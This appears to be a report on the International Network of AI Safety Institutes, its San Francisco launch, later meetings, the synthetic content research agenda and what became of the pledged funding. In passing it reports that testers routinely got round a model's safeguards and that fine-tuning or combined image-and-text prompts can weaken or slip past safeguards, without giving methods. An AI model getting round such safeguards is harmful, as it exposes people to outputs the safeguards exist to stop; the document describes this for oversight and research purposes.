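# The AI safety institute network's work on synthetic content and risk assessment

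## What is the Network, and what did it start in San Francisco?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) is a group of ten public bodies that study and test advanced AI for their governments. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 and started two projects there, alongside some joint testing of AI models. One was research on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with more than $11 million pledged. The other was an attempt to agree on how to judge the risks of an advanced AI system, with a joint statement. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which official documents sometimes shorten to NAAIMES.

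### What an AI safety institute does

A government sets up an AI safety institute to have its own staff who can examine AI models. These institutes mostly do testing and research. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) also tasked its members with helping governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI systems and suggesting ways to reduce them. The term "advanced AI system" covers the most capable systems of the day, general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task, and similar AI.

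The British and American governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at an AI safety summit in the UK. A year later, TIME reported from San Francisco on a typical piece of their work. The two institutes had just tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic, before its release. They measured its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards, the measures built into a model or system to stop harmful outputs. They found that the safeguards could be "routinely circumvented", as earlier research had found for other companies' models.

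The idea of linking such institutes dates from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. There, ten countries and the EU pledged to set up institutes and a network between them, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. China attended but did not join the pledge. Six months later the Network had ten founding members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya.

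Some of these members had no institute in the strict sense. The EU gave the role to its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. When the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources signed a cooperation agreement with Canada, it announced that Australia did not plan to open an institute until the first half of 2026. Having an institute also does not make a country a member. Germany does not belong to the Network in its own right, although its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) expected the institute to work with international partners on common standards.

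The members set themselves four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting test results, and inclusion, which means sharing tools and information with countries in all regions and at all levels of development. All four are qualified with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The mission statement describes a forum and gives it no power to bind members or stop a company from releasing a model, so the Network's publications are advisory, even for its own members.

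### The meeting and its three tracks

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the San Francisco meeting, and the US AI Safety Institute chaired it. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. Companies, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network also took part. Besides safety, the hosts wanted to avoid a patchwork of national rules that could slow innovation, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (NIST, 2024). At the meeting, they also announced a US taskforce on AI and national security, which was not part of the Network.

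Donald Trump had won the US presidential election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, and TIME wrote that it was unclear what this would mean for the US institute, which chaired the Network.

The hosts divided the meeting into three tracks. The first dealt with synthetic content, which means text, images, audio or video that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. Much ordinary photo editing now involves some AI, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) lists what counts as significant alteration among its open questions. The members in San Francisco were worried about harms including sexual images of children, sexual images of adults who never consented to them, fraud and impersonation.

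According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the first track covered safeguards and content transparency techniques. Safeguards stop a model or system from producing harmful images. Content transparency techniques give people access to information about where content came from and how it has changed. A watermark, for instance, is a signal embedded in the content that software can detect and that is meant to be hard to remove. Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. Australia and Canada led the Network's work in this area. In San Francisco, the members had an outline of a research agenda, funding pledges, and a plan to write shared principles in time for a summit in Paris the following February.

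The second track was testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first joint testing exercise as a pilot for larger ones.

Risk assessment was the third track. The EU AI Office, with the UK, coordinated a joint statement on it that the members endorsed in San Francisco. The statement describes a good assessment as actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

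The second and third tracks both deal with how dangerous an AI system is, but the second covers evaluations and the third covers risk assessments. An evaluation tests what a model or system can do, or how it behaves. The Claude test was an evaluation, and it showed that testers could get round the model's safeguards, but not whether anybody was likely to get hurt. To judge that, an assessor has to ask who would want to misuse the model, whether its answers would add much to what they could find in a library, what else they would need, and how many people they could then harm. A risk assessment combines the test results with the answers to these questions to judge how likely and how severe the harm is, so that somebody can decide whether to release the model, strengthen its safeguards or hold it back.

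A risk model is an account of how a test result could lead, step by step, to real harm, and not all evaluators use one. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post by the British institute, UK AISI, still listed as unresolved the question of whether evaluations should use risk models at all. Some participants in the Network's discussions had pointed out that many evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, are not designed to measure risk. That seems right as a description, but it also means that a government can collect many evaluation results and still lack a risk assessment.

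### From San Francisco to Seoul

After San Francisco, the Network held its meetings alongside larger events, either a government AI summit or a major machine learning conference (ICML or NeurIPS).

| Date | Place | Held alongside | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–21 November 2024 | San Francisco | (own meeting) | Mission statement, three tracks, pledges, joint statement on risk assessment |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Second joint testing exercise |
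| July 2025 | Vancouver | ICML | Synthetic content agenda, third joint testing exercise |
| First week of December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | New name, UK as coordinator |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Meeting announced; no public record of an outcome |
| July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | First best practice document |

There are few records of the Paris meeting. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said its delegation attended the Network's second meeting while at the summit of 10 and 11 February. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) mentions a joint test in Paris.

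In 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Canadian institute is also abbreviated CAISI, so "US CAISI" is clearer.

The American change went beyond the name. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, charged US CAISI with writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and with helping industry develop voluntary standards. The purpose of its membership shifted as well. Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, had told the San Francisco meeting: "We can't release models that are going to endanger people". In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the aim is to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".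 (The same release credits US CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, when the body still had its old name.)

The two name changes had stirred speculation about where the Network was heading, Yoo (2025) wrote in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*, after an interview with the head of the South Korean institute. All three tracks were still running at that point, and delegates planned to present findings from each when they met in Vancouver from 14 July. After the meeting, the same official told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that the members had agreed to keep working together although their governments' approaches were diverging. They had discussed renaming the Network to follow the British and American example, but the proposal failed because some members opposed it. The UK was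 to take over the leadership from the US after November.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed representatives of nine members at the Vancouver meeting, all except Kenya. Nine members also supported the synthetic content agenda that Australia and Canada published that week. Kenya was among them, but the United States was not listed.

Five months later, in San Diego, the group adopted the new name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change on 9 December 2025 and attributed it to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK government did not explain how the members who had objected in July came to accept the name. It also announced that the UK would become "Network Coordinator". This title replaced "chair", which the US had held, and UK AISI later described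 it as a role for 2026. US CAISI hosted the meeting and stayed in the group.

The discussions in San Diego were about automated evaluations, in which software runs a model through a large set of test questions and scores the answers. UK AISI wrote in its February 2026 post that the Network had "re-focused" on the science behind evaluation, which is clearly the second of the three tracks from San Francisco. The post does not mention synthetic content, and it addresses risk assessment only through the open question about risk models.

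That post and the NIST release of 13 February 2026 both mentioned talks planned for the AI Impact Summit in India later that month. It is hard to establish whether the members met there as planned. No public record of an outcome can be found, and UK AISI's July review of the year's work goes from the February post to Seoul without mentioning India.

The Seoul meeting is better documented. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network had the same ten members, and the meeting coincided with the completion of its first best practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document is intended for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the user of a model. Part of its advice concerns capability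 elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can really do. The members chose to focus their next guidance on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision.

### After July 2026

No public record can be found of a further meeting or decision by the Network between Seoul and early December 2026, but a wider agreement did mention it. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. That evening the Élysée published the resulting agreement as its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a shared public repository. The full text,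 in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also recognises the role that the Network "can play" in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare across countries.

The declaration's phrase "can play" commits nobody to much. The declaration gives the Network no task, budget or deadline, and does not mention synthetic content. Accounts differ on who signed. The Dutch government listed nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six, without Japan, Sierra Leone or the UK. The Dutch list is probably more reliable, since it comes from a signatory. It includes four of the Network's ten members. The United States, which had founded the Network two years earlier, sent its Treasury Secretary, Scott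 Bessent, to the discussions but did not sign.

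## What does the synthetic content agenda ask researchers to find out?

The research agenda that Australia and Canada published in July 2025 grew out of American work from the year before. Its closest forerunner is the US AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*, a one-page call to action dated 17 October 2024, five weeks before the San Francisco meeting. The institute asked funders, academics, companies and civil society groups for "urgent and actionable research" on how to make watermarks more robust, where content authentication systems had security gaps, and how the spread of these systems would affect the flow of information in different countries. It also asked for social science research on trust, fraud and impersonation, and the effects of using generative AI in education, counselling and caregiving.

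For details, the institute referred readers to *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024), a report by its parent agency, NIST. The 2023 US executive order on AI had assigned NIST the report. NIST published a draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June, according to its *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*. It released the final version in November, when the Network first met.

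NIST surveyed ways to record where content came from, detect AI-made content, and stop models from producing sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. It also listed gaps in the research. For example, it called for watermarks that anyone can check without learning how to forge them, and detectors that can locate the synthetic part of a mostly real photo. It also called for evidence on how often people try to remove watermarks and how often they succeed.

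The agenda borrows a good deal from this report. Its definitions of watermarking and content authentication are based on the report's, and some of its sentences are almost word for word the same, such as a warning that people can accidentally edit out a small visible watermark. The agenda's footnote dates the report to April 2024, the month of the draft. The agenda also includes all the technical problems from the call to action, but it leaves out some of the American topics, among them copyright, the use of AI in counselling and caregiving, and "digital personhood authentication", which means proving that a human is behind an online account.

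More awkwardly, the agenda encourages researchers to test whether models generate sexual images of children but does not mention the legal obstacles to such tests. NIST had pointed out that producing these images is generally illegal, which makes safeguards harder to test, and that companies have no legal immunity when they test their own models in this way. It had asked for research on how such laws affect testing.

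The agenda also grew between the San Francisco and Vancouver meetings. In its fact sheet on the launch, NIST listed three priority topics: the security and robustness of existing transparency techniques, new techniques, and safeguards in models. It included social science only as a recommended approach. The Network then gathered comments from members and outsiders, and by July 2025 the agenda treated the effects of synthetic content on society as a separate question, with four sub-topics.

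### Harms and the state of the science

The synthetic content agenda, as published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists three main ways synthetic content causes harm. Some content is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children. Some imitates real people or organisations convincingly enough for criminals to defraud somebody or ruin a reputation. And if anybody can spread undetectable fakes of real events, people may lose trust in institutions and the ability to tell what is real, which the agenda also describes as a harm to individual autonomy.

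These harms call for different remedies. A label can help against fraud, which depends on deceiving the victim, but it does little for a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image, because NIST wrote that such victims suffer humiliation whether or not the image is labeled. The agenda therefore relies mainly on safeguards for that kind of content, and it relies on transparency techniques for the rest. The Canadian government's web version makes this division a little clearer, since its question about safeguards refers to "inherently harmful outputs", while the Australian version has only "harmful outputs".

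The agenda concludes that "no single technique or mitigation" for transparency can reliably protect people against synthetic content that they do not recognise as synthetic. NIST had made the slightly milder claim that none of the techniques was a comprehensive solution on its own. According to the agenda, some techniques are promising but few people use them yet, and others are unreliable. Researchers have found attacks on even the strongest watermarks. Signed metadata has problems when several organisations edit the same file or when the file moves between platforms. Detectors usually give a probability, which is hard to interpret without a plain explanation, and teachers cannot rely on them to decide whether a student wrote an essay. Most research on detecting synthetic text has also dealt with English and a few other languages with plenty of data.

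The agenda also cites dissenting researchers, who think that watermarks and similar markings can be reliable against less sophisticated adversaries and can reduce harm at scale. The two views are compatible, because a watermark that an expert can remove may still expose a scammer who doesn't try to remove it. The value of watermarks therefore depends largely on how much of the harm comes from people who would make the effort, and nobody seems to know. NIST noted that removing a watermark generally takes some work or computing power, and called it an open question how far this would hold back malicious users.

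### The four questions

The agenda has four questions, with fifteen suggested sub-topics between them.

The agenda first asks how researchers can evaluate and improve safeguards, especially several layers of safeguards working together. It also asks how to stop models from producing sexual images of people who have not consented, and calls for independent academics to do more of this research, because well-resourced companies now do much of it. It suggests classifiers that check a model's output, and "concept erasing", which means retraining a model so that it no longer produces sexual images but otherwise works as well as before.

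Two further sub-topics concern how existing safeguards can fail. The first is fine-tuning, in which users train a model further for a particular purpose, as they often do. Early research has found that even small, apparently innocent adjustments can weaken a model's safeguards. The agenda calls for benchmarks (standard tests) to measure this effect, and for methods of checking that nobody has secretly removed a model's safeguards. The second sub-topic concerns models that accept text and images together. A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can together form a request for something harmful, and a safeguard that checks them separately may miss it.

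The second question is how to evaluate content transparency techniques. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in the agenda that they need evaluation because an attacker could attach a false history to a file, a minor edit could destroy the true history, and the record could expose private information about the file's creator. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a watermark is hard to remove, the person whose details it contains will also struggle to remove it, and others can use it to track that person without consent. Metadata may threaten privacy more than watermarks do because it typically holds more information about the creator and the edits.

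The agenda suggests mapping the standards now in use, since weaknesses often show up only when a file passes from one device or platform to another. The best known is a specification for signed metadata from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group. The agenda also lists an open-source labelling specification, a blockchain-based system, and a standard for digital fingerprints, which are identifiers that software computes from the content itself. It also calls for benchmarks of how well watermarks in images, audio, video and text withstand removal, tampering and forgery.

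The remaining sub-topic is better evaluation in general. The agenda reports a lack of systematic, realistic and standardised tests. It asks how test data could come closer to what people meet online, how to test across languages, and which qualities matter besides the usual performance scores. NIST's report gives an example of this gap. In 2024 the main evaluation of C2PA's specification was C2PA's own, and it looked for ways the system could harm people. NIST pointed out that this kind of exercise does not measure how well a system delivers its intended benefits.

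The third question is the broadest. It covers how synthetic content spreads, how people use transparency techniques, and how both affect society. The agenda says there is "very little understanding" of the effect on public trust. It proposes that researchers classify synthetic content by its effect on trust and identify which threats transparency can help address. It also asks how people interpret a label, what the label should tell them, who should see it, and when people should be able to opt out. According to the agenda, these questions matter because the techniques only help if a large part of the population uses them.

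Research cited by NIST suggests that these questions matter. Information about the origin of manipulated media lowered people's trust in it, as intended. But when the researchers marked that information as incomplete or falsified, people trusted the content less than when they saw no such information, even if the content was not deceptive. NIST concluded that, if the effect is widespread, showing people flawed information about a file's origin could be worse than showing them none.

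Another sub-topic of this question is the effect of transparency techniques on media outside the Global North, because some measures can deepen existing digital divides. The human rights organisation WITNESS had looked into how content authentication could harm human rights, and the agenda calls for much more evidence of this kind. The last sub-topic is the labelling of real content. If cameras and news organisations certify their pictures, a genuine picture without a certificate may look suspicious, and somebody could use this to discredit it.

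The agenda also leaves open how much AI editing makes a picture synthetic. Its glossary defines nine terms but not "synthetic content", whereas NIST had adopted a definition from the executive order. Research teams that draw the line in different places will get different figures for how much synthetic content there is and how well detectors find it.

The fourth question, about new approaches that could support or advance transparency techniques, is more of a mixed bag:

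- Text watermarks made with existing methods do not survive translation, so the drafters want ones that do.
- Detectors that look only at the content itself are more likely to flag English essays by second-language learners as AI-generated. The drafters want a benchmark for such detectors and fewer false alarms.
- Detection often falls short in practice when it relies on a single piece of content. It could also take account of who posted the material, which accounts are connected and what else they posted, especially since some networks mix real and synthetic material.
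- Few researchers have studied how people in high-risk settings interpret a detector's results and act on them. WITNESS already brings journalists and fact-checkers into the detection of deepfakes.
- Many of the problems with security, privacy and robustness come from weaknesses in the underlying algorithms, so the drafters want researchers to identify these and develop better methods.

The borders between the questions are loose. A benchmark for detectors, for example, could come under the second question as easily as the fourth.

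### Legal weight and supporters

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates the agenda 14 July 2025, the day the Vancouver meeting was due to begin. The agenda is not binding, and the members "independently determine their areas of focus and prioritization". Its supporters commit only to using it as a reference when they consider their plans and priorities, so a government could meet that commitment without doing any work on synthetic content.

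The nine supporters are all the members except the United States. Its absence is striking, given how much of the text derives from American documents. NIST reported that, before the San Francisco meeting, the US institute and the EU AI Office had expressed a shared interest in tools for watermarking content and tracing its origin. The United States still led the Network in July 2025 and sent a representative to Vancouver. Although the United States is not among the supporters, the drafters introduce the four questions in the name of "the Network."

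The agenda gives no reason for the omission, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives none in its account of the Vancouver meeting, which describes the agenda as the work of "members of the Network". The European Commission's account, published three days after the agenda, covers only the testing. The omission does not show that the US government objected to the research or was leaving the group. The US was still a member a year later.

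The US is not named among the agenda's supporters. In practice this changes little about anyone's obligations, since supporters have hardly any, but it means the US government did not promise even to consult the agenda when planning its own research.

### The agenda as a research plan

Before the network's members met in San Francisco, the Washington think tank CSIS urged them in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* to set out objectives, deliverables, timelines and ways of cooperating. The agenda sets broad objectives, but it has no deadlines or measures of success and does not assign any of its fifteen sub-topics to a member.

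The agenda also describes its list as "neither exhaustive nor ranked by importance", but individual sections stress the importance of several topics. It calls both independent research on sexual imagery and the new methods under the fourth question "crucial". It describes more benchmarking of watermarks as "necessary" and says the research community "should prioritise" the effects on society. This gives little help to a funder choosing which projects to support.

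The agenda's own reasoning could probably have supported some order of priority. Without agreed tests for transparency techniques, it is hard to know whether a new technique is better than the old ones. That is an argument for funding evaluation early, though the agenda does not make it.

The members could also have set some targets. One suitable measure for detectors, which NIST describes, is how much synthetic content a detector catches when it wrongly flags no more than, say, one in 10,000 human-made items. The members could have picked a figure and checked a few years later whether any detector had reached it. But a single target for the whole field would have been somewhat arbitrary because, as NIST also warned, a score means little outside a particular use. An error rate that is tolerable for a platform sorting posts may be disastrous for a student whom a teacher accuses of cheating.

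There is a reasonable case for leaving the agenda open. The drafters found little consensus on which research matters most, so a ranking would have suggested more knowledge than anyone had. Most of the people they hoped to reach work for universities, companies or foundations and do not take instructions from the Network. A broad list helps them see where their skills or money might fit. The members also have very different budgets and concerns, and fewer than nine might well have supported a text that gave each of them tasks.

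These are good reasons for making the agenda voluntary and not ranking its topics, but weaker reasons for leaving out any follow-up. Even with a voluntary agenda, members can note which sub-topics they intend to take up and set a date for reviewing progress. Without such notes, it is very hard to tell later whether the agenda prompted a piece of research or somebody would have done it anyway.

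## Who promised the $11 million, and what did it pay for?

Three government bodies and three private organisations promised the money in San Francisco. The American hosts presented the pledges as a response to the outline of the research agenda. As far as public records show, none of the six funders had linked a finished project to its pledge by December 2026. Some of them still paid for research on synthetic content, and the AI Safety Fund published enough documents to compare the research it requested with the projects it chose.

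### Six pledges and their sum

| Funder | One year | Full term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US development aid agency | $3.8 million | $3.8 million | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million | No end date | Research on identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
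| South Korea, through its AI safety institute's programme | $1.8 million | $7.2 million over four years | Research and development on detecting synthetic content and preventing its harms |
| Knight Foundation, a US funder of journalism and the arts | $3 million | $3 million | Scholarship in line with the agenda |
| AI Safety Fund, a fund backed by AI companies and philanthropists | $1 million | $1 million | Safeguards that reduce risks from what models produce |
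| Omidyar Network, a US philanthropic organisation | $250,000 | $250,000 | Support for the agenda |
| Total | $11.27 million | $16.67 million, with one Australian year | |

The figures come from NIST's fact sheet on the launch, the only primary record of the Knight and Omidyar pledges found so far. The hosts advertised "more than $11 million" without showing how they calculated it. Counting one year of each pledge gives $11.27 million, so they probably included only the first year of the Korean and Australian money. Counting all four years of the Korean money raises the total to $16.67 million. If CSIRO also kept paying for four years, the total would be $20.93 million.

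However it is calculated, the total mixes different kinds of money. USAID's $3.8 million was for capacity building, research and the deployment of safe AI in the countries where the agency worked. Research on synthetic content was only one part of this, and NIST did not say how large a part. About a third of the advertised $11 million may therefore have had little to do with synthetic content. NIST also wrote that CSIRO "is investing" its 2.2 million Australian dollars a year, which could describe a budget the agency already had rather than new money.

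The funders did not pool their money. NIST listed each pledge separately and mentioned no joint account, shared application process or reporting requirement, so each funder could choose its own projects by its own rules. The agenda that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published eight months later is meant to encourage funding, but it sets up no fund and does not mention the pledges. Seven of the Network's ten members pledged nothing in San Francisco, including Canada, the agenda's co-leader, which has paid for projects separately.

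### USAID closes

Counted over one year, USAID's pledge was the largest, but the agency had the least time to deliver it. It had set the money aside for the US fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025. On 10 March 2025, less than four months after the San Francisco meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. Rigas (2025), a State Department official, told the Senate that summer that USAID no longer existed as of 1 July.

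No record has come to light of what happened to the $3.8 million. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) covered several of the agency's AI programmes, but not this pledge. A USAID employee told the outlet that the government had cancelled contracts for detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a cough and for an early warning system for famine. It had also cancelled a programme with the Mozilla Foundation that promoted responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and other countries, which put $1.8 million of federal funding at risk.

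Outsiders struggled to find out even which contracts had survived. Rubio said 5,200 had been cancelled, but a week later the government's own list included only about 2,900 cancellations. A State Department spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that critical programmes were still active but did not say whether any involved AI.

Shortly before the pledge, in September 2024, the U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024) announced $1.3 million to launch USAID's "Responsible AI funding". Part of the money pledged in San Francisco could have gone through the same channel, but neither announcement connects the two sums.

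Probably little or none of the $3.8 million reached researchers working on synthetic content. An agency can designate money for a purpose long before it signs a contract, and USAID does not seem to have announced any award under this pledge. The State Department took over some of USAID's work, but according to Rigas only the functions and programmes that fitted the new administration's priorities. Research on synthetic content did not obviously fit those priorities, since in the same month the United States was missing from the list of countries supporting the Network's agenda. USAID may still have signed an agreement in the two months before the change of government, or a small project may have survived under another name.

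Without USAID, one year of the remaining pledges comes to $7.47 million, and the total reaches the advertised "more than $11 million" only if the later years of Korea's pledge are counted. The closure also changed where the money was likely to go, because only USAID had pledged money specifically for work in partner countries overseas. The agenda called for much more research on how transparency techniques affect media outside the Global North, but none of the other five funders promised to pay for it.

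### Deepfake detection in Australia

CSIRO has published plenty of research on synthetic content, most of it about deepfakes (realistic but false pictures, videos or recordings made with AI). In March 2025 it published a study with Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. The researchers assessed 16 leading detectors, and none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes, according to CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025). They also drew up a five-step framework with 18 factors they considered essential to detection. These include the type of deepfake, how the data is prepared, and how developers train and validate the detector, according to Information Age's *Deepfake detectors don't work in the real world*.

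One reason for such failures is that developers generally build a detector around particular ways of making fakes. The detector learns the traces those methods leave, and a fake made in another way may not have them. Adelaide University's *AI-driven sensemaking and Multi-Detector Fusion for Attributing and Detecting Synthetic Media*, which describes a PhD project in a CSIRO programme, gives this as the reason no single detector works on every kind of synthetic content. The student is to develop methods for combining the results of several detectors and interpreting them together. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, according to Lot Fourteen's *CSIRO Industry PhD Program (iPhD)*, so CSIRO was still starting new work on the subject almost two years after its pledge.

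Kristen Moore, a co-author of the study of 16 detectors, told InnovationAus in *Deepfake detectors vulnerable ahead of election* that CSIRO's researchers were also developing detection models that use audio, text, images and metadata together. The agenda's drafters later proposed a similar approach, looking beyond a single piece of content.

Moore also worked with colleagues from Federation University and RMIT University on a detector for fake audio that can keep up with new kinds of attack. Criminals use cloned voices to get past voice-recognition checks and to impersonate people. In Italy, some business leaders paid after scammers used a clone of the defence minister's voice to demand €1 million, The Australia Today's *Australian researchers launch new tool to outsmart rapidly evolving audio deepfakes* reported. A detector trained only on the latest fakes tends to get worse at recognising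 old ones. In "rehearsal", developers counter this by keeping a small store of earlier examples and mixing them into each new round of training. The Australian method, Rehearsal with Auxiliary-Informed Sampling, uses additional information about the recordings to choose which ones to keep.

All this fits the purpose of the pledge very well, but no public document found so far connects the two, so it is unclear whether the pledge paid for any of the work. CSIRO announced the study of 16 detectors less than four months after the San Francisco meeting, so the researchers had probably done much of the work before the meeting. The same is probably true of a method by which CSIRO and its partners add "noise" to pictures so that AI models cannot learn from them. It won an award at a security conference in early 2025, and researchers normally submit papers to such conferences many months ahead.

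If CSIRO was describing a budget it already had, it could have kept its promise by carrying on as before. The research would still have been useful, but it would not have added to what Australia was already doing. Determining whether the pledge added money would require knowing what CSIRO spent on synthetic content in the year before it, and that figure does not seem to be public.

### South Korea's four-year pledge

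South Korea promised more than anyone else over the full term, and it should still be paying. If it paid the first instalment in 2025, it should have spent $3.6 million by the end of 2026, with two more years of payments to come. The money was to go through the programme of the country's AI safety institute, which is part of a government laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI).

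The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Research* describes its work only broadly, mentioning the development of fundamental AI safety and research on future risks. The institute knew of the Network's work on synthetic content, which it listed as the first track in a 2025 presentation. The rise in deepfake crime was one reason for Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon's meeting at the institute that October, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Visits AI Safety Research Institute*. But no project, budget line or publication under the $7.2 million has come to light, though Korean-language budget records may well contain one.

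Other Korean bodies have done a good deal of work on deepfakes in the meantime:

- Kang, Jeong and colleagues, a team that included Simon Woo of Sungkyunkwan University, built a set of 62,000 deepfake images and 8,000 videos for testing detectors. They chose fakes that people cannot tell from real pictures, as Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *HiDF*, explained, because tests with cruder fakes can make a detector look better than it is.
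- Woo received an award from the science minister in November 2025 for research on deepfake detection, and his team had worked on the core technology in a project under the ministry, Sungkyunkwan University announced.
- The National Forensic Service developed a model for analysing suspected deepfakes and used it in 15 cases in the first half of 2025, according to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes... Completion of Detection Model Development* (2025). In one of them, during the presidential election, it found small discrepancies in the voice of a candidate who seemed to say things that he or she had never said.
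- The science ministry set up a working group on deepfake research with the police, the forensic service, other ministries and ETRI, as Digital Today reported.

These efforts show that the Korean state takes deepfakes seriously and pays for research on them. They are weak evidence about the pledge, because the government had promised to spend that money through the AI safety institute, whereas the results come from a university and a forensic laboratory. ETRI's seat in the working group is the closest link, but a weak one, since ETRI is much larger than the institute it hosts.

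The institute's priorities may also have changed. In October 2025 its head told Yoo (2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*) that AI safety institutes were turning from theoretical threats posed by foundation models to security risks such as malicious use. Malicious use includes deepfakes made for fraud or sexual abuse, so this shift did not necessarily hurt the work on synthetic content and could even have helped it.

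### Knight and Omidyar

The Knight Foundation's promise of $3 million was the most closely tied to the agenda, since the money was for "scholarship aligned with" it. Kindora, a website that compiles the grant reports US foundations must file with the tax authorities, lists Knight's largest grants under the year 2025. None of the descriptions of grants worth $800,000 or more mentions the agenda or synthetic content. One grant is for exactly $3 million, but it pays for placing reporters in local newsrooms.

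The closest match is Knight's $1.26 million grant to expand the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University. Knight also gave $1 million to an initiative on media, technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania and $989,500 for a centre on social media and politics at New York University. Researchers at any of these could study how synthetic content affects public trust, which is one of the agenda's four questions. But Knight has long funded research on news and the internet, and the grant descriptions are so general that they would have fitted its programme equally well without the Network.

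The tax data rule out a single $3 million grant from Knight that was reported that year and described as support for the agenda. Knight could still have made a series of smaller grants, which would fall below the top of the list. The year may also be when Knight filed the report rather than when it made the grants, in which case some payments under the pledge would appear only later.

Omidyar Network's $250,000 is even harder to find because it is so small. In December 2023 the organisation announced a $30 million programme to put the immediate risks of AI ahead of existential ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Its pledge to the institute network was less than 1% of that sum, and nobody has said whether it came from the same budget. The grants at the top of Kindora's *Omidyar Network Fund Inc* are several times larger, including $1.25 million to the Santa Fe Institute for research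 on political economy. The $250,000, perhaps split between two or three recipients, would be much further down. No matching grant has come to light.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund's pledge is the easiest to follow because the fund published both its call for proposals and its list of grantees. Four AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic partners set up the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over.

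The fund moved quickly. On 16 December 2024, less than four weeks after the San Francisco meeting, it opened a call for research proposals with a deadline of 31 January. But the call was mainly about AI agents. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) had the title "AI Agent Verification and Evaluation" and listed five areas:

- systems for proving an agent's identity
- oversight of agents that organisations already use
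- unexpected behaviour in complex agents
- ways for humans and AI systems to supervise increasingly autonomous AI
- synthetic media authentication

The last area, which closely followed the Network's concerns, covered tests of the security, robustness, privacy and fairness of transparency techniques. It also covered research into how well watermarks, signed metadata and digital fingerprints withstand removal, tampering and forgery in images, audio, video and text. The July 2025 agenda contains a sub-topic in almost the same words, so whoever wrote the call had probably seen the outline from San Francisco.

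Even a good proposal on watermarks would have been at a disadvantage. The fund planned to judge each proposal's impact by whether it could make interactions with AI agents more secure and help evaluate agents' safety, and a benchmark for watermarked photographs does neither directly. Projects also had to focus on the most capable AI models and finish within a year, with a budget of no more than $500,000. At that limit, the pledged $1 million would have paid for two projects.

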